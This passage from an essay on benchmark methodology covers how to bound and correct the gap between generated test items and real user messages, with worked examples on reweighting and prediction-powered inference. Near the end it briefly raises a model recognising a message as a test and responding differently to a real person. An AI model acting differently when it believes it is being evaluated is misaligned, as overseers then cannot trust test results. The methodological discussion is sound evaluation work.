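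Different detectors can also give very different lower bounds on D for the same kind of text. In the PersonaFactory study, the human raters were 55% accurate, but they may have been guessing, so their result doesn't show that D was above zero. The trained classifier was 84.6% accurate, which means that D was at least 0.69 if half of the texts it classified were real.

Judges do better when they see several texts from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that with a D of 0.1, an ideal detector would score only about 60% on single texts by a standard measure that corresponds to accuracy on pairs, but its performance would approach 100% as the number of texts grew. A developer could therefore show a judge ten generated messages or ten real ones and ask which kind they are. By the same reasoning as before,

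D ≥ 1 − (2(1 − a))^(1/10).

An accuracy of 90% on such sets proves only that D is at least 0.15. It would show that the generator's messages have recognisable patterns, but most individual messages might still be indistinguishable from real ones.

### When readers can't tell

If readers are right half the time, both formulas give a D of at least 0, which was already certain, but they set no upper limit on D. So the model's score may not carry over to real users, even though people couldn't tell the texts apart.

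In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) give the extreme example of a generator that produces one perfectly good sentence over and over. A reader who sees the sentence once will do no better than chance at telling whether a machine wrote it. Yet the distance between the generator's output and human writing is almost 1, because people write millions of other sentences. They conclude that a detector with limited information can show that a generator is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

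They also measured how much readers miss in headlines that a model wrote for news stories. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each headline was, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the model's headlines from human ones. The classifier was wrong 46% of the time with only the ratings, and 13% of the time when it also received the probability that the model assigned to each headline. Adding the probabilities raises the lower limit on D from 0.08 to 0.74.

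The model had been set to prefer its most likely words. Without that setting, the error rates were 29% from the ratings alone and about 27% with the probabilities added. The setting made each headline look better to people, but it also made the headlines less varied, so the whole collection was easier to tell from human work. These models were small by today's standards, but a developer who keeps only the items that raters like best could cause the same problem.

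A large distance doesn't prove a large difference in scores either. By definition, D is at least as large as the difference in how often any one feature occurs. In the PersonaFactory study, 55% of WildChat messages had no final punctuation mark, compared with 3% of messages in two synthetic collections. This feature alone makes D at least 0.52. But a missing full stop is unlikely to prevent a model from working out that a girl can't attend school. In the formula for G − N, g and n would then be nearly equal, so the scores would barely differ.

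### What readers miss when they check items one by one

Even a perfect reader who judges each item separately can't tell what is missing from the set, whether its proportions are right, or which texts the developer threw away.

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) studied 16,447 real requests for advice from three public collections of chats. They found a recurring style of message that is often long but contains little usable information. In one example, someone who runs a hospital describes the business, the main doctor's record and a patient in Canada, but only hints at the question. Models gave a direct answer to 19% of these messages, compared with 67% of messages in a more ordinary style. The models asked for clarification only slightly more often, in 8.1% of cases compared with 6.7% for ordinary messages.

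Readers would approve every item in a benchmark even if it left out vague requests entirely. Baek and colleagues argue that hand-written benchmarks such as MT-Bench do leave them out, because their requests are clear and specific. Generated items probably leave them out too, since a model instructed to imply a particular fact will usually write a message with a clear purpose.

A developer can look for gaps in a generated test by taking a random sample of real messages and finding the most similar generated item for each. Real messages with no close match show what the test leaves out. Searching the generated items for recurring names, places and plots shows where the test repeats itself.

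*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a benchmark has no items within some range of difficulty, a model can improve greatly in that range without any change in its score. Running the same items more often doesn't reveal the improvement.

**How often each situation occurs.** The long, uninformative style made up 16% of the advice requests in WildChat, 8% in LMSYS, another collection, and between 2% and 7% on the platforms in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users chose to share. Even real data therefore doesn't provide one correct frequency. Combining each style's average rate of direct answers with its share of WildChat gives an overall rate of about 51%. Leaving out the uninformative style would raise that to 57%. With LMSYS's shares, the rate would rise from 53% to 56%. (A direct answer isn't always the best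 response, so these figures don't measure quality.)

Equal weights can also make a system look too reliable. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), tasks lie along a line divided into regions, and a system is less certain in wider regions. Suppose two regions have widths of 1 and 3, and uncertainty equals width. A benchmark that counts each region once gives an average uncertainty of 2. Users land in the wider region three times as often, so they face an average of 2.5. If the boundaries fall at random along a long line, users face twice the benchmark's average uncertainty.

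Sun and colleagues offer a limit on the benchmark's error that, unlike D, takes near misses into account. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculate how far the items would have to move, on average, to match the intended mix. Suppose the average move is 0.1, and the gap between two models' scores changes at a steady rate along the scale, by at most 50 points in total. The benchmark can then misstate the gap by at most 5 points. If the true gap is larger than that, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

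This approach works if scores change gradually with difficulty, but a small change in wording may shift them abruptly, since adding the word "kafala" to a message could give a model the answer. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, items would have to move by 0.1 or more to be evenly spread. They use an even spread as a neutral default when nobody knows the right mix, so the result doesn't show that these benchmarks misrepresent real use.

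Discarding items whose intended meaning readers can't recover, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, makes a test fairer, but real users also send unclear messages, and no one filters those out.

In an invented case, informed readers could recover the hidden content of 40% of real messages. A model handles 80% of those messages well and 20% of the rest. On a test that contains only recoverable items, it scores 80%. On real messages, it scores

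0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%.

The estimate would still be 36 points too high even if every item in the test were flawless. If the developer knew the 40% but had no information on the other messages, the real score could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. The ceiling formula for model scores has the same structure, but it concerns the few unrecoverable items left in a test, whereas here such items are most of what users send.

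The missing messages also call for a different skill, which is asking a question or stating an assumption when a text doesn't contain enough information. A test with only recoverable items rewards confident inference and never penalises a model for guessing when it should have asked.

### The strongest claim each check supports

A check can justify trust in the items without supporting a claim about users. The table starts with the weakest claim about the tested model's behaviour and ends with the strongest. Some rows in between cover checks that concern only the items.

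| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A model fails one item that informed readers recovered and found natural | This failure can occur |
| Readers recover most of a random sample of items | Most items in the set contain enough information for such readers |
| Raters score generated and real texts about the same | These raters see no large difference in naturalness |
| Judges do no better than chance at picking the generated text | These judges found no difference they could use |
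| Judges reliably pick the generated text | The two kinds of text differ by at least a calculable distance |
| Models rank the same on generated and human-written items | For similar models, the generated test can stand in for that human-written test when ranking them |
| A model fails 20% of a random sample of generated items | It fails about 20% of what this generator produces under these instructions |
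| People grade the model on a random sample of real messages | This is how often the failure occurs among these users at this time |

Combining several of the upper rows doesn't give the last one. A developer whose items have perfect recovery and excellent ratings, and whose judges perform at chance, still has no estimate of how often real users run into the problem.

Some researchers limit their claims in this way. Hota and Jokinen distinguish the results on their own 30 messages from "external validation on naturally occurring prompts". Baek and colleagues wrote ten prompts to check the tool that measured their features. It gave prompts full of specifications an average of 4.75 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 2.78 for prompts about atmosphere and feeling. According to the paper, such prompts "validate construct direction, not absolute accuracy on naturalistic data". The tool's scores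 could rise and fall when they should and still be too high or too low.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call HearsayBench a "diagnostic probe" for one kind of failure. The regions it covers come from the human rights reports they used, and all the messages are in English. Its average scores therefore don't measure how often people in any of those regions get unusable advice from a chatbot.

### Correcting the estimate with real messages

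If a developer can get some real messages, the simplest correction is to reweight the generated items. In an invented test of 400 items, the proportions differ from those among real messages.

| Main obstacle | Share of the test | Share of real messages | Model's score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Distance or cost | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Health or literacy | 25% | 40% | 50% |

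The model's plain average on the test is 75%. With the real shares as weights, it is

0.1 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 64%.

Finding the real share of each obstacle requires sorting real messages by obstacle, but not grading the model's responses to them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends, when feasible, weighting by how often users meet each kind of task.

The 64% is right only under two conditions, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states for the general case. The test must contain every group that occurs among real inputs, and within each group, inputs and correct answers must have the same distribution in the test as they do in real use. The first condition fails if many real messages don't reveal the obstacle at all, because no weight can make up for a group with no items. The second fails if real users with health problems write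 shorter and vaguer messages than the generator does.

A small sample of graded real messages can correct for both failures. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy labels:

estimate of N = average prediction on all real messages + average of (true score − prediction) on the labelled sample.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 real messages and runs the tested model on all of them. An automated judge, which doesn't know what the users left unsaid, marks 70% of the responses as good. The developer also draws 200 of these messages at random, asks the users what they had expected the chatbot to understand, and has people grade the responses against those expectations.

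| Of 200 responses | People: good | People: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 108 | 36 |
| Judge: bad | 4 | 52 |

The judge approved 144 of the 200 responses (72%) and people approved 112 (56%), so the judge's approval rate was 16 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70% − 16% = 54%. This is 21 points below the plain average on the generated test and 10 points below the reweighted one.

The 95% margin of error is about 5.9 points, compared with 6.9 points for an estimate from the 200 human grades alone. The gain is small because the judge's grades differed from the human grades on 40 responses. If the judge had wrongly approved 16 responses and wrongly rejected 2, the margin would be about 4.1 points. An inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the labelled messages are a random sample.

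Scores on generated items could also serve as the predictions, so that every real message about distance or cost would get a prediction of 70%, for example. This would hardly narrow the margin, because a group's average is a poor guide to any one message. Once a developer has labelled real messages, the generated items add little to the estimate of the average, though they remain useful for finding out what goes wrong.

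A random sample is hard to get. Users who agree to explain a message may be more patient or in less trouble than those who refuse, and people with the most to hide are the least likely to answer. The developer can at least compare the automated judge's verdicts for the two groups. If the judge approves 72% of responses to users who agreed and 50% of responses to those who refused, the estimate of 54% is probably too high.

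Even without an automated judge, a random sample of 100 real messages gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Readers' judgments that generated items are convincing can't provide a margin of error for real messages, however many readers agree.

### When generated items are still the better choice

For some questions, a random sample of real messages is impossible to get or would be useless. Suppose one message in 100,000 comes from someone in hereditary debt bondage. A random sample of 10,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none, and a developer who wanted 100 of them would need to search about 10 million. A developer can write or generate 100 such messages in a day.

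Privacy is another reason. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and many would not want a stranger to grade the conversation. HearsayBench avoids the problem because its authors invented every message. Generated items can offer the same protection if the generator doesn't reproduce private text from its training data.

Collecting real messages can also put people in danger. A woman who asks how to leave a violent husband may be using a phone that he checks, and a follow-up question from a researcher could reveal what she wrote. A product that hasn't launched has no users to ask.

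In these cases, showing that a failure can occur may be enough for a developer. When Iranmanesh and colleagues gave models the message from the child in debt bondage at a brick kiln, some advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models suggested contacting the local authorities. A developer can see that this advice could be disastrous, and should fix it, without knowing how many North Korean teenagers use chatbots.

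Readers' checks are most valuable when a model fails an item. If informed readers can work out the situation behind the message and think a person in that situation might really write it, the developer can't dismiss the failure as the result of a bad item. It also helps to confirm that the model didn't treat the message as a test, since if it did, it might respond differently to a real person.

A model's success on generated items is weak evidence that it will succeed with real users. If it passes all 400 items in a random sample from a generator, its failure rate on that generator's output is probably below 0.75%. Its failure rate with real users could still be high, because they may write in ways that the generator never does.

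Invented items also let a developer change one detail and keep everything else the same, which chat logs rarely allow. In the message about the twin brother, for example, a developer can replace the brother with a twin sister and see whether the model still infers a ban on girls' schooling. Baek and colleagues found that models respond differently to different styles of asking, but they can't say that style caused the difference, because their logs don't contain the same person making the same request in two ways.
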